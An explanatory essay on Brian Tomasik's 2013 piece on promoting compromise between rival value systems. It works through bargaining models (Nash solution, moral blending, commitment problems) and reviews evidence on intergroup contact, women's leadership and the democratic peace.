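# Brian Tomasik's "Possible Ways to Promote Compromise"

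## What is the essay, and why would rivals with different values compromise?

*Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* is an essay by Brian Tomasik, a former software engineer who writes about ethics and preventing suffering. It lists ways to make people, countries and value systems more likely to strike bargains than to fight for total control. A value system here is a set of things that a person or group wants for their own sake. In a compromise, parties with different value systems each accept less than total victory because each expects to do better that way than by fighting. Tomasik wrote the essay in autumn 2013, a few months after he helped start the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small think tank that published it on its website. He last updated it on 5 February 2016. The essay is still on the website, though the institute has since become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

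Tomasik drew the ideas from political science, international relations, sociology and ethics. The essay's fourteen short sections, many only a few paragraphs long, cover liberal education, reputation scores, democracy, alfalfa exports, women's political power, world government and machine translation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, comes up briefly twice, first as something that two great powers might race to build and again in a discussion of whether the spread of game theory is beneficial. Tomasik does not rank the proposals by how promising they are. He spends little time on why anyone should want compromise because he had made that case in another essay a few months earlier.

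### Tomasik and the institute

Tomasik studied computer science at Swarthmore College, graduated in 2009 and spent the next four years at Microsoft, working on the relevance of Bing's search results. He writes in the *History of this website* on Essays on Reducing Suffering that before 2006 he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" who thought creating new happiness was a moral priority. Then he read the philosopher David Pearce and met a friend who held that no amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering, and he came to agree. He calls people whose main moral aim is to prevent suffering "suffering reducers", and counts himself among them.

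FRI began in July 2013 with no money. Volunteers did all the work that year, and the institute spent US$28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. Tomasik left Microsoft in October 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, so he wrote the essay at about the time he turned to research. He later raised the institute's entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee.

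*Our Mission*, Lukas Gloor's old statement of FRI's purpose, described research on how to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future through "effective, robust and cooperative strategies". FRI was particularly concerned with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth. FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, partly because its staff found the old name "confusing and grandiose" for what they did (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). A small group with an unusual moral view has an obvious interest in compromise, since it is unlikely to win a fight for total control.

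### The case for a bargain

Tomasik makes the argument for compromise in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, which he first wrote on 26 July 2013. On how to get more cooperation, he simply refers the reader there to *Possible Ways*, which reuses the main example from *Gains from Trade*.

In the essay's example, two factions are racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering they contain. Animal welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild drastically, even if most wild habitats have to go. The winner can impose its values on every part of the universe that Earth's descendants could reach. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. If total victory is scored as 100 and total defeat as 0, each side's expected score is 50. The pair (50, 50) is the disagreement point, the scores the two sides can expect if they don't bargain.

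But the ecologists don't value all wildlife equally. They may care more about the diversity of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. Some might be content with lifelike robot animals, or with simulations of wildlife without the suffering. So the welfarists can offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least (insects that no large animal depends on, for instance), and to keep some of everything. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get a certain 60 instead of an expected 50. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

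The 60 is a made-up number, and some of the concessions may be worth less than they look. Tomasik notes that the robots would probably suffer to some degree too. He also notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to know there were predators in his woods, but said that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. The argument still holds, because it only requires that the ecologists mind some losses less than others.

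The point can be generalized with a graph that has the welfarists' value, W, on the horizontal axis and the ecologists' value, D, on the vertical. If the two sides fight for everything, their expected values lie on the straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0), at a point determined by the odds. The best available bargains form a frontier between the same endpoints. If that frontier bows outward, above the line, then whenever the outcome of a fight is uncertain, there is a bargain both sides prefer to fighting.

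Tomasik uses the curve D = 100 − W²/100 as an illustration, where D is the ecologists' score and W is the welfarists'. Its slope is −W/50, so the ecologists lose about W/50 points for each additional point the welfarists gain. Near W = 0 they lose almost nothing, because the welfarists are taking insects nobody will miss. The loss rises to one point at W = 50 and to two by the end, when only the most treasured ecosystems are left. The frontier bows outward because the ecologists first give up what they value least. At W = 50 the ecologists still have 75, compared with an expected 50 from an even fight. The two sides do equally well at about 61.8 each, close to the 60 in the story.

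### Who gets how much

Both factions would do better at many points on the curve than by fighting, so they still have to choose one. John Nash gave economists their standard treatment of this problem in his 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible bargain that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions: it leaves no joint gain unused, it treats identically placed parties identically, it ignores the removal of options the parties would not have chosen anyway, and it does not depend on the units in which anyone measures their own value. The last condition matters here because there is no common scale for comparing an ecologist's satisfaction with a welfarist's. With even odds, the Nash point on Tomasik's curve is about W = 60.8, D = 63.1.

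Tomasik then changes the odds. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. The disagreement point moves to W = 20, D = 80, and neither side will accept less than that. Some rows from his calculation:

| Welfarists' value (W) | Ecologists' value (D) | Welfarists' gain (W − 20) | Ecologists' gain (D − 80) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.00 | 0 | 16.00 | 0 |
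| 28 | 92.16 | 8 | 12.16 | 97.28 |
| 32 | 89.76 | 12 | 9.76 | 117.12 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 36 | 87.04 | 16 | 7.04 | 112.64 |
| 44.72 | 80.00 | 24.72 | 0 | 0 |

In Tomasik's rows, which go up in steps of two, the product peaks near W = 34, D = 88. To find the exact maximum, we set the derivative of (W − 20)(20 − W²/100) to zero. This gives 3W² − 40W − 2000 = 0, whose positive root is W = 33.3, and then D = 88.9. The welfarists end up with two-thirds more than they could expect from the race, and the ecologists gain about nine points on top of an already strong position.

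A well-known alternative to Nash's rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for, which on this curve means W = 33.5, D = 88.8. Equal gains in points would mean W = 30.6, D = 90.6. The choice among these rules matters much less here than the odds, which moved the welfarists from about 61 to about 33. Bargaining theory does not guarantee that the parties will reach any of these points. If each side simply announces a demand, every split in the table is an equilibrium, because a side that asked for more would lose the deal and one that asked for less would only end up with less. With three or more factions, some may also do better by leaving the general bargain and making their own.

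All of these rules start from the disagreement point, so the result depends on each side's chance of winning a fight, not on equal shares or moral merit. An even-handed arbiter might want to give both of the 80–20 factions 61.8, but the ecologists would refuse because fighting is worth 80 to them. Tomasik concedes that this offends common intuitions about fairness and democracy. He writes that compromise is "might makes right" and that "there seems no way around it". A faction may care about every organism equally, but it still cannot make a stronger rival accept terms worse than a fight.

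Tomasik also thinks the argument works without any sympathy for the other side. For example, he has serious reservations about space colonisation but is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering. This position has a harsh consequence for the cause he cares about most. The wild animals in the example have no chance of winning the race, so they have no share of their own in the bargain, and their suffering counts only to the extent that the welfarists have power.

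Power can also change, so the timing of a bargain matters. Tomasik compares a young movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon refused a 5.75-billion-dollar offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its stock market value was below that. Waiting was a mistake for Groupon, but Tomasik expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, and says he would not settle early for small concessions.

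### When compromise gains nothing

The outward bow is an assumption about what people want, and *Gains from Trade* contains cases where it is stronger, weaker or absent.

The case for compromise is stronger when a party is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure share to a gamble that would give it the same share on average. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and would gain little from a second galaxy. Her chance of winning a race for the whole future is tiny, but a bargain could satisfy her almost completely while taking very little from everyone else.

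Risk-neutral parties, who value half the resources exactly half as much as all of them, can still gain from compromise if they need different things. Tomasik imagines a faction that needs planets rich in iron and carbon to make paperclips swapping resources with one that needs energy from stars to run simulations of happy minds.

Without that difference, the gain disappears. Suppose one faction wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, both are risk-neutral, and the paperclip faction has twice the power. A guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth exactly as much to the paperclip faction as a two-thirds chance of getting everything, and the same is true of one-third for the staple faction. The frontier is the straight line, and neither faction has a reason to prefer the bargain. But even a small change can create a gain. If someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip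 inside, the staple faction can offer to put paperclips in its staples in return for more than a third of the resources, and both factions do better.

Fighting also wastes nothing in these examples, which is rarely true of real fighting. Elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik considers two evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows. They could split the harem equally and avoid injury. If a contest destroys anything of value, even the paperclip and staple factions can gain by avoiding it. The political scientist James Fearon based an explanation of why wars happen on the same observation.

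Some agents would prefer the gamble. Tomasik describes one who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter in reach, a 50% chance of M is worth M²/2 to this agent, while a certain half of M is worth (M/2)² = M²/4, so fighting is twice as good as sharing. If two such agents faced each other, the frontier would bow inward, and an even split would give each 25 on the 0–100 scale, compared with an expected 50 from the race. They could still agree to toss a coin for everything if fighting would leave less for the winner, but the loser would have to accept the result.

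Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare. His only evidence is the general observation that people satisfy their most important concerns first. This is reasonable for most human wants, but less obviously so for an ideology whose followers regard anything short of total victory as failure.

The argument also assumes that the parties keep the bargain, and most of *Possible Ways* is about this assumption. Tomasik likens the race for the first AGI to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game played once in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If ecologists promised the welfarists a third of the future and then gained sole control of the AGI, nobody could hold them to the promise. Peaceful societies use contracts and courts to enforce agreements, but Tomasik describes AI development as more of a "wild west".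 Several of his proposals therefore try to provide a way to enforce agreements, or to make cheating visible and less worthwhile. The proposal he puts first, moral blending, would remove the need for enforcement by moving each side's values towards the other's until people wanted the compromise for its own sake.

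## Can people's values and loyalties be changed so that they favour compromise?

Moral blending, which Tomasik calls a "moral melting pot", starts when people with different moral views spend time together and come to sympathise with each other. Suppose every deep ecologist and animal welfarist came to care equally about ecosystems and animal welfare. Whoever won the race would then follow their own moral instincts, and Tomasik expects the result to be roughly the bargain that two equally strong factions would have struck.

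Blending two sides' values may be a form of compromise, or it may just replace two old moralities with a new one. Tomasik thinks the label matters less than whether both sides would agree to the blend beforehand. He says they should, as long as it weights their values roughly in proportion to the power each side already has.

Tomasik sees emotions as evolved commitments. Love commits people to care for a partner, and anger commits them to hit back at an intruder even when doing so harms them. Sympathy for a rival's values could commit people to a compromise in the same way. He admits that this is crude compared with a carefully designed bargain, but it works now, without institutions that can enforce contracts into the far future. He gives the example of religious tolerance, which may have grown partly out of Europe's wars of religion. The Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the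 Thirty Years' War in 1648, also helped, and he thinks formal agreements and moral values can each lead to the other.

### Does a blend match the bargain?

We can check this with the curve from *Gains from Trade*, D = 100 − W²/100. On a natural reading of "caring half about each", a blended person picks the point where W + D is highest. There, 1 − W/50 = 0, so W = 50 and D = 75. Compared with an even fight, the ecologists gain 25 points and the welfarists gain nothing. The Nash bargain would have given the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. Blended people stop at W = 50 because each further point for the welfarists would take more than a point from the ecologists, and they care equally about both.

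The weaker side does worse still. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and everyone's values shift to match, people will maximise 0.2W + 0.8D, which gives W = 12.5 and D = 98.4. The welfarists could expect 20 from fighting, so they should refuse to blend on these terms.

More generally, if the welfarists' chance of winning is p and the blend gives their values a weight of p, they get 50p/(1 − p), compared with 100p from a fight. They therefore do worse by blending than by fighting when p is below 50%, and the ecologists do worse when p is above about 61%. On this curve, blending in proportion to power makes neither side worse off only if p is between those two values. To reach the Nash bargain in the 80–20 case, the welfarists' values would need a weight of 40%, twice their share of the power.

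Blending works better on a different curve, the quarter circle W² + D² = 100². An equal blend there gives both sides 70.7, which is exactly the Nash bargain. With 80–20 weights the welfarists get 24 and the ecologists 97, so both do better than they would by fighting, although the Nash bargain would give the welfarists about 42. The result also depends on how somebody decides to weigh one side's satisfaction against the other's. If blended people counted each of the ecologists' points double, an equal blend on the original curve would leave the welfarists with 25. The Nash bargain would stay where it was, since it doesn't depend on anyone's units.

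Tomasik discusses a closely related problem. He considers finding a compromise by adding up the factions' values, weighted by power. He finds that this works for the paperclip and staple factions, but not once the staple faction can offer to put paperclips inside its staples, because the sum doesn't include the leverage this gives it.

Getting started is also awkward. Take an even race on the quarter circle and judge each outcome by the values people held beforehand. If only the welfarists blend, they share when they win and get nothing when they lose:

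| | Ecologists blend | Ecologists don't blend |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfarists blend** | 70.7 each | Welfarists 35.4, ecologists 85.4 |
| **Welfarists don't blend** | Welfarists 85.4, ecologists 35.4 | 50 each |

Blending values is a prisoner's dilemma. It removes the need to enforce the final bargain, but each side still has to trust the other to blend too. Tomasik describes the same problem for factual beliefs. Alice thinks the world has 180 countries, Bob thinks 210, and the right answer is about 195. If Bob alone moves to 195, their joint estimate falls from 195 to 187.5, so he would have done better to stay at 210. The problem matters less when people don't decide as factions, such as when a school or a mixed neighbourhood changes people on both sides at once.

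### When people don't want their values changed

Tomasik thinks both sides might accept a blending of their values even when the result doesn't reflect their relative power, because neither can predict which view people will favour after hearing both. Each side tends to think its own position is obviously more sensible, so each may expect to win more people over. The exceptions are groups that expect to lose members, which is why some religions and cults discourage close ties with outsiders. He quotes Paul's warning to the Corinthians against being yoked together with unbelievers. He has some sympathy for this worry, since an altruist has good reason to hesitate before marrying someone who spends everything on expensive cars and cruises.

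In *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik distinguishes persuasion that people welcome, such as evidence and clear thought experiments, from underhanded methods, such as deceptive images and ominous music. Someone who changes an open-minded person's view by fair argument does that person a favour. But Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because his present self doesn't want anyone killed.

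The hard case is Farmer Joe, who believes Black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want to hear otherwise. Tomasik accepts that persuading Joe technically harms him, even if the argument is purely intellectual. He adds that a power-weighted compromise would be more than 99% against slavery anyway, and that Joe might sell his consent for a couple of shirts. This is consistent with the rest of his theory, in which Joe loses because he has few allies, but the theory gives little guidance on which values deserve to survive the compromise.

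### Moral truth or convergence?

Tomasik also looks for ways that both moral realism and anti-realism could make people more open. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this.

A reflective realist is unsure what the moral truth is and treats other people's disagreement as evidence that they may be mistaken. If everyone were a reflective realist and knew what the others believed, people would still be uncertain, but they would have no altruistic reason to fight. An anti-realist may still prefer the values they would hold after learning more and having more experiences, and other people's views are a hint of what those values might be. This reasoning is likely to produce less agreement, because there are many ways to imagine a wiser self and they don't all yield the same values.

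Tomasik adds a third route for relativists, who think no moral view is more right than another and so should be happy to try out other people's views. This is his weakest argument, because relativism doesn't imply that we should leave other people alone, which is itself a moral view.

Tomasik finds arguments on both sides about whether moral realism or anti-realism does more to help people's values converge. Realists have persecuted heretics and fought ideological wars because they were sure they had the truth. But most people in history were realists, so there are few anti-realists to compare them with. A modest realist moves towards the views of people who disagree. An anti-realist may decide that if values are arbitrary, "I may as well push for what I want", and care no more about a human opponent than about a creature that only wants to sort pebbles. Or the anti-realist may notice that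 their own values come from the wiring of one particular brain, feel that everyone is in the same position, and even feel some sympathy for the pebble sorter.

Tomasik would not promote moral realism even if it were better for peace, because he thinks it is confused. He asks why he should care about a moral truth that commanded him to torture babies. He compares promoting realism to telling children about Santa Claus so that they behave. This works only for a while, and it works least well on the intelligent people who are likely to have the most power over the future. He also worries that pure anti-realism could encourage each group to retreat into its own values. He would rather promote convergence itself as a goal. His model is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that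 their wishes agree.

That seems the right choice, though he offers no evidence about how people with different metaethical views behave. In his examples, the realist is flexible out of modesty and the anti-realist out of sympathy, so their views about moral truth explain very little of their flexibility.

### Making "us" larger

The more practical proposals start with liberal education, which exposes students to other cultures and to classmates unlike themselves. Tomasik also suggests interfaith dialogue, case studies of opponents who found common ground, and books and television that convey what it is like to be someone else. He notes that cities are more cosmopolitan than the countryside, but isn't sure that city life is the cause. He doesn't expect easy gains, because so many people already work on reducing hostility between groups, but he calls these efforts relatively "safe bets" because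 they have wide support. He thinks the effect of making existing education more liberal would be easier to judge than the effect of more schooling, which has many side effects.

People form sides easily, which makes all of this harder. Shared symbols and rituals bind a group together but usually make it more hostile to outsiders. People favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups at random. Tomasik cites a 2012 study by Neha Mahajan and Karen Wynn in which infants who couldn't yet talk preferred a puppet that liked the same food as they did, Cheerios or graham crackers. Anger strengthens the bias, and so does the belief that one side can gain only what the other loses.

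Nationalism is the largest working example of shared loyalty. It holds countries together through fierce internal disputes, but also sets them against each other. Tomasik points out that loyalties once limited to a tribe of 150 now cover more than a billion people in China, so he thinks extending them to the whole world, then about seven billion people, is "not too much". He doesn't know how cost-effective promoting internationalism is compared with other causes, but thinks it is very likely good. The extrapolation is shakier than he makes it sound, because every nation has other nations to define itself against, and a world community would have no outsiders unless there are extraterrestrials. He does consider that possibility, and says it would be a tragedy if human unity led to fiercer wars with aliens.

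Cultural exchange is Tomasik's main way to build wider loyalties. He credits the friendship between the United States and Europe partly to the many Americans of European descent. Such ties can also bias foreign policy towards one country. His example is American Jews' support for Israel, which he says arguably does more harm than good to international peace. He would prefer a population so mixed that no single country gained an advantage. Other channels, which he takes from Michael Auslin's history of US-Japan relations, include cultural societies, Fulbright scholarships, and trade in music, food and sporting talent such as baseball players. Nintendo and Jackie Chan may have reduced hostility among millions of people who never took part in an exchange.

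The most specific project comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell's interview with George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist. In the 1990s Perkovich helped with a programme that brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan. Both countries opposed it, and it closed because participants had trouble getting visas. Tomasik suggests reviving it, since he thinks a war between the two is arguably the most likely in the world to become nuclear. Visas would still be a problem, because governments control who crosses their borders, and those that most need such a programme may be the least willing to allow it.

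### What contact between groups does

The case for exchange draws on the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. Contact should reduce prejudice between groups that meet as equals, cooperate, share a goal and have the support of the authorities. Tomasik says the idea has "extensive empirical backing" and cites, through Wikipedia, an analysis of 515 studies that found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact and the absence of conflict. He also mentions the political scientist Robert Putnam's finding that more diverse communities sometimes show less trust.

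*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined the 515 studies, which covered 250,089 people in 38 countries. The average correlation, about −0.21, was between contact and prejudice, not contact and conflict. Contact accounted for only about 4% of the variation in prejudice, but more contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the samples. Only 36 of the 696 samples in the main analysis came from true experiments. In the rest, tolerant people may have sought out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp countered that the relationship was stronger where participants had no choice about meeting the other group. However, the overall relationship disappeared in one of their tests for unpublished null results.

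Randomised experiments deal with the question of choice directly. In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and two colleagues found 27 such experiments that measured outcomes at least a day after contact began. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). But larger studies found smaller effects, and the average was 0.016, almost zero, in the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plans in advance. No study tested the effect of racial or ethnic contact on people over 25, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to influence policymakers.

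Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, ran one of those three experiments, with 849 young Christian and Muslim men in a riot-prone part of Nigeria. Some took a 16-week computer course in mixed classes and others in classes of their own religion. Prejudice didn't change. Men from mixed classes discriminated less than men from single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination.

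Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, came closer to the ideal conditions. She recruited 42 amateur football teams of Christians whom the Islamic State had displaced, and gave each team three new players for a two-month league. By random assignment, the newcomers were Muslims on some teams and Christians on others. Players with Muslim teammates were:

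- 13 percentage points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team next season
- 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize
- 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later

There was no detectable change outside football. Players were no more likely to use a voucher at a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul or to attend a mixed dinner, and they felt no more comfortable about having Muslim neighbours. They had made friends with some Muslims, but their views of Muslims in general had not clearly changed. Moral blending needs that broader change, because most members of two large factions will never meet.

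*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard 2026), the newest analysis, covers 61 papers and more than 30,000 people. The average effect of contact between groups is 0.29 standard deviations, roughly equal to giving a partner one more token out of ten in a trust game. It falls to 0.24 after a correction for publication bias and to 0.15 in studies registered in advance. Only 8 of the 209 measured outcomes were significantly negative, so contact seldom backfires. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2025) counts only the main outcomes that researchers named in advance in 41 registered experiments. It finds an effect of 0.08 standard deviations for contact alone, enough to move the share of people answering yes to a question from 50% to 54%, and 0.13 for contact combined with something else, such as training. It also finds weaker effects on attitudes to the whole group than on relations with the people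 met.

So contact probably helps a little. The evidence supports Tomasik's phrase "safe bet" better than his phrase "extensive empirical backing". But these studies mostly concern ethnic, religious and similar divisions, and only two of Clochard's 61 papers dealt with politics. Researchers have barely tested whether contact would bring together people who disagree about what is valuable. Less prejudice may not mean less conflict, either. The political scientist H. D. Forbes argued that contact can cure individual prejudice without curing group conflict, though Pettigrew and Tropp, who report his view, dispute it.

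Dialogue may do more than acquaintance alone. Lowe's 2024 draft describes an experiment in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door in Florida to talk about transgender people and ask residents to take their perspective. Tolerance rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and stayed higher for at least three months, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. Later experiments found effects about half as large, and one found that arguments without the perspective-taking had no effect. These results are encouraging for the part of Tomasik's melting pot that relies on sympathy, but less so for the part that relies on argument.

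Lowe's draft also reports a trial of two-week camps for 412 Hindu and Muslim boys in West Bengal. The camps modestly improved relations between the two groups, and the gains in friendship lasted a year. Lectures on an inclusive Indian nationalism seem to have helped, but singing and dancing together seem to have added little. People can apparently be taught to identify with a larger "us", at least when it is a national one.

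Friendlier relations may disadvantage a weak faction. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, examined 98 studies of disadvantaged groups and found that members with more intergroup contact tended to support social change less. These are correlations, so contact may not be the cause. If it is, mixing with opponents could lead a small movement, such as suffering reducers, to ask for less than its power would get it, much as the welfarists did on the 80–20 curve. Tomasik also wonders whether contact with animals, direct or through the media, could make people care more about animal suffering, which would strengthen the movement before it bargained.

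### Would more power for women mean less war?

Tomasik's last proposal about attitudes is to give women more power. He argues that women are on average less competitive and far less violent than men because they had less to gain from risk during human evolution. A man could father many more children by winning status or wars, while the number a woman could bear was limited. He infers that, other things being equal, a country should behave more peacefully as its women gain power. David Pearce, the philosopher who influenced Tomasik's views on suffering, suggested female-only leadership as a way to reduce war.

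Tomasik has doubts about Pearce's version because it won't happen soon, the contest for office might select the most competitive women, and some willingness to fight is useful for deterrence and humanitarian intervention. He settles for the more modest aim of empowering women.

Several well-known women have led their countries in war. Catherine the Great of Russia fought the Ottoman Empire twice, Indira Gandhi led India in its 1971 war with Pakistan, and Margaret Thatcher sent a task force to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982. All three had fought hard for power, which fits Tomasik's worry about which women reach the top. Catherine overthrew her husband, and Gandhi and Thatcher beat male rivals in their own parties. Maria Theresa, by contrast, inherited the Habsburg lands in 1740, but Prussia invaded within months, and she spent years trying to win back the province of Silesia.

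A handful of female rulers is enough to show that putting a woman in charge doesn't always make a state peaceful, but too few to show whether women go to war less often than men would in their place. These rulers are much weaker evidence about the modest aim, because a woman can rule a country where other women have almost no political power.

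## Can institutions, openness and better knowledge make bargains hold?

States, whoever leads them, sometimes fight when both would have done better to bargain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders who know war is costly would do this. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, the range of such bargains is at least as wide as the two sides' combined costs, here $40.

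Rational states can still fail to agree on a deal within that range. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it. They may be unable to commit to a deal. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide, though Fearon finds this explanation less convincing. Most of the remaining proposals in *Possible Ways* deal with one of these obstacles, although Tomasik doesn't arrange them that way.

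### Openness, spies and reputation

Suppose both states in the example are sure they would win. Each then values war at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. If they shared what they knew, they would discover that they can't both be right. But each wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

A warning is therefore hard to believe when a bluffer could give it just as easily. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Mobilising troops is more convincing because a bluffer would hesitate to do it, but it can also start a war.

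Sometimes a state can't prove its strength without giving up some of its advantage. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise, and a better-informed Russia might have been too. But Fearon points out that Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

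Tomasik wants governments to be more open with each other, partly so they can check that others are keeping arms-control treaties. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on a paradox that the physicist Leó Szilárd noticed. A country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing a surprise attack. The enemy has more reason to trust its own spies than the other side's diplomats. This helps a country that has nothing to hide, but it would not have helped Japan before its attack on Pearl Harbor.

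For individuals, Tomasik suggests "karma" scores that go up or down depending on how people treat each other. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Defecting gains a player 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. If the victim can lower the defector's karma score, and the lost reputation is worth more than 2 points, cooperating is better either way. Slashdot and Quora already had such systems when Tomasik wrote, and the writer David Brin imagined digital glasses that would show the scores of strangers on the street.

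The scores would help only if people used them to punish cheating. Tomasik complains that people judge each other over sex, religion and irreverent jokes, which he says is one reason they want privacy. A faction with an unusual moral view could lose points for that view even if it never broke a promise.

Tomasik takes the danger of tyranny seriously but thinks privacy isn't the only protection against it. He favours Brin's idea of "sousveillance", in which citizens watch the people who watch them. He admits it is hard to know where to draw the line on government surveillance, and says abuses cause justified outrage that makes useful surveillance harder too. Sousveillance seems a weak safeguard by itself. Citizens can film a police officer, but they can't easily inspect an intelligence agency, and a government becoming tyrannical can stop them from trying.

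Tomasik also suggests helping opponents settle factual disputes and giving them more equal information, since well-informed sides usually do best by compromising. But he cautions that more knowledge in general also brings dangers sooner and leaves less time to negotiate.

More information may not bring peace even when it arrives in time. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became readier to fight, because they realised he wanted more than they were willing to give. Private information is also a poor explanation of long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

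### When neither side can trust a promise

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. In *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik puts a lot of hope in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where players can punish a cheat in the next round. Fearon explains that repetition doesn't help the gunslingers because a dead player can't punish anyone.

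States can face the same problem if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose that in the $100 example whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55, so each state needs at least $55 to keep the peace, and $100 is too little to give both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a war they started simultaneously, but neither could rely on the other to honor the split.

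A shift in power can also ruin a bargain. Suppose the states are dividing $100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps everything from then on. One state has an 80% chance of winning if it fights this year, but only 20% from next year. Fighting costs each state $20, so war now is worth $780 to the declining state and $180 to its rising rival. Both would do better if the rival gave the declining state $79 every year, which would leave them with $790 and $210. But from next year the declining state could expect only $160 from fighting, so the rival would have no reason to give it more than that over the remaining nine years. Even if the declining state got the whole $100 in the first year, it would end up with $260. It therefore attacks now, although both states know exactly how strong they are and neither wants a war.

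Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that would strengthen whoever got them, such as the Golan Heights. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes rivals will make a deal before a new technology changes their relative strength. The rising side can sometimes solve it by giving up some of its new power, which may prevent an attack.

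### Do democracy and trade keep the peace?

Tomasik says people will compromise only if they are confident the bargain will last, which requires a strong rule of law. Democracy lets them fight over policy with votes and money instead of violence. He argues that a power-weighted democracy should leave every faction better off in expectation than a violent contest. Real democracies give everyone one vote, however, so a faction with few voters and many soldiers might still expect more from a coup. Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 cross-country studies and found support for only a modest pacifying effect of democracy on conflict within states.

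The evidence on wars between countries is much stronger. In 1964 Dean Babst went through a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, reports that later researchers mostly confirmed the pattern.

It is harder to show that democracy causes the peace, because democracies also tend to be rich and to trade with each other, and either could be the real reason. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to explain the pattern away. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking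 and lung cancer. Such a cause could still exist, but it would have to be much more powerful than any proposed so far.

Tomasik's explanation is that democratic leaders have to care more than autocrats about public goods, including peace. That would make democracies peaceful towards everyone, but they aren't. Democracy Action Lab reports a 1989 study in which Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found that democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, and that they did start conflicts with non-democracies.

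Fearon's own explanation fits the evidence better. An elected leader who makes a public threat and backs down may lose votes, so other governments have more reason to believe the threat. Two democracies can therefore learn each other's limits without fighting. Others think democracies trust each other because they are used to settling disputes peacefully at home. The political scientist Christopher Layne found little sign of such trust in four crises where democracies nearly fought. In his account, leaders held back because of national interest and relative power.

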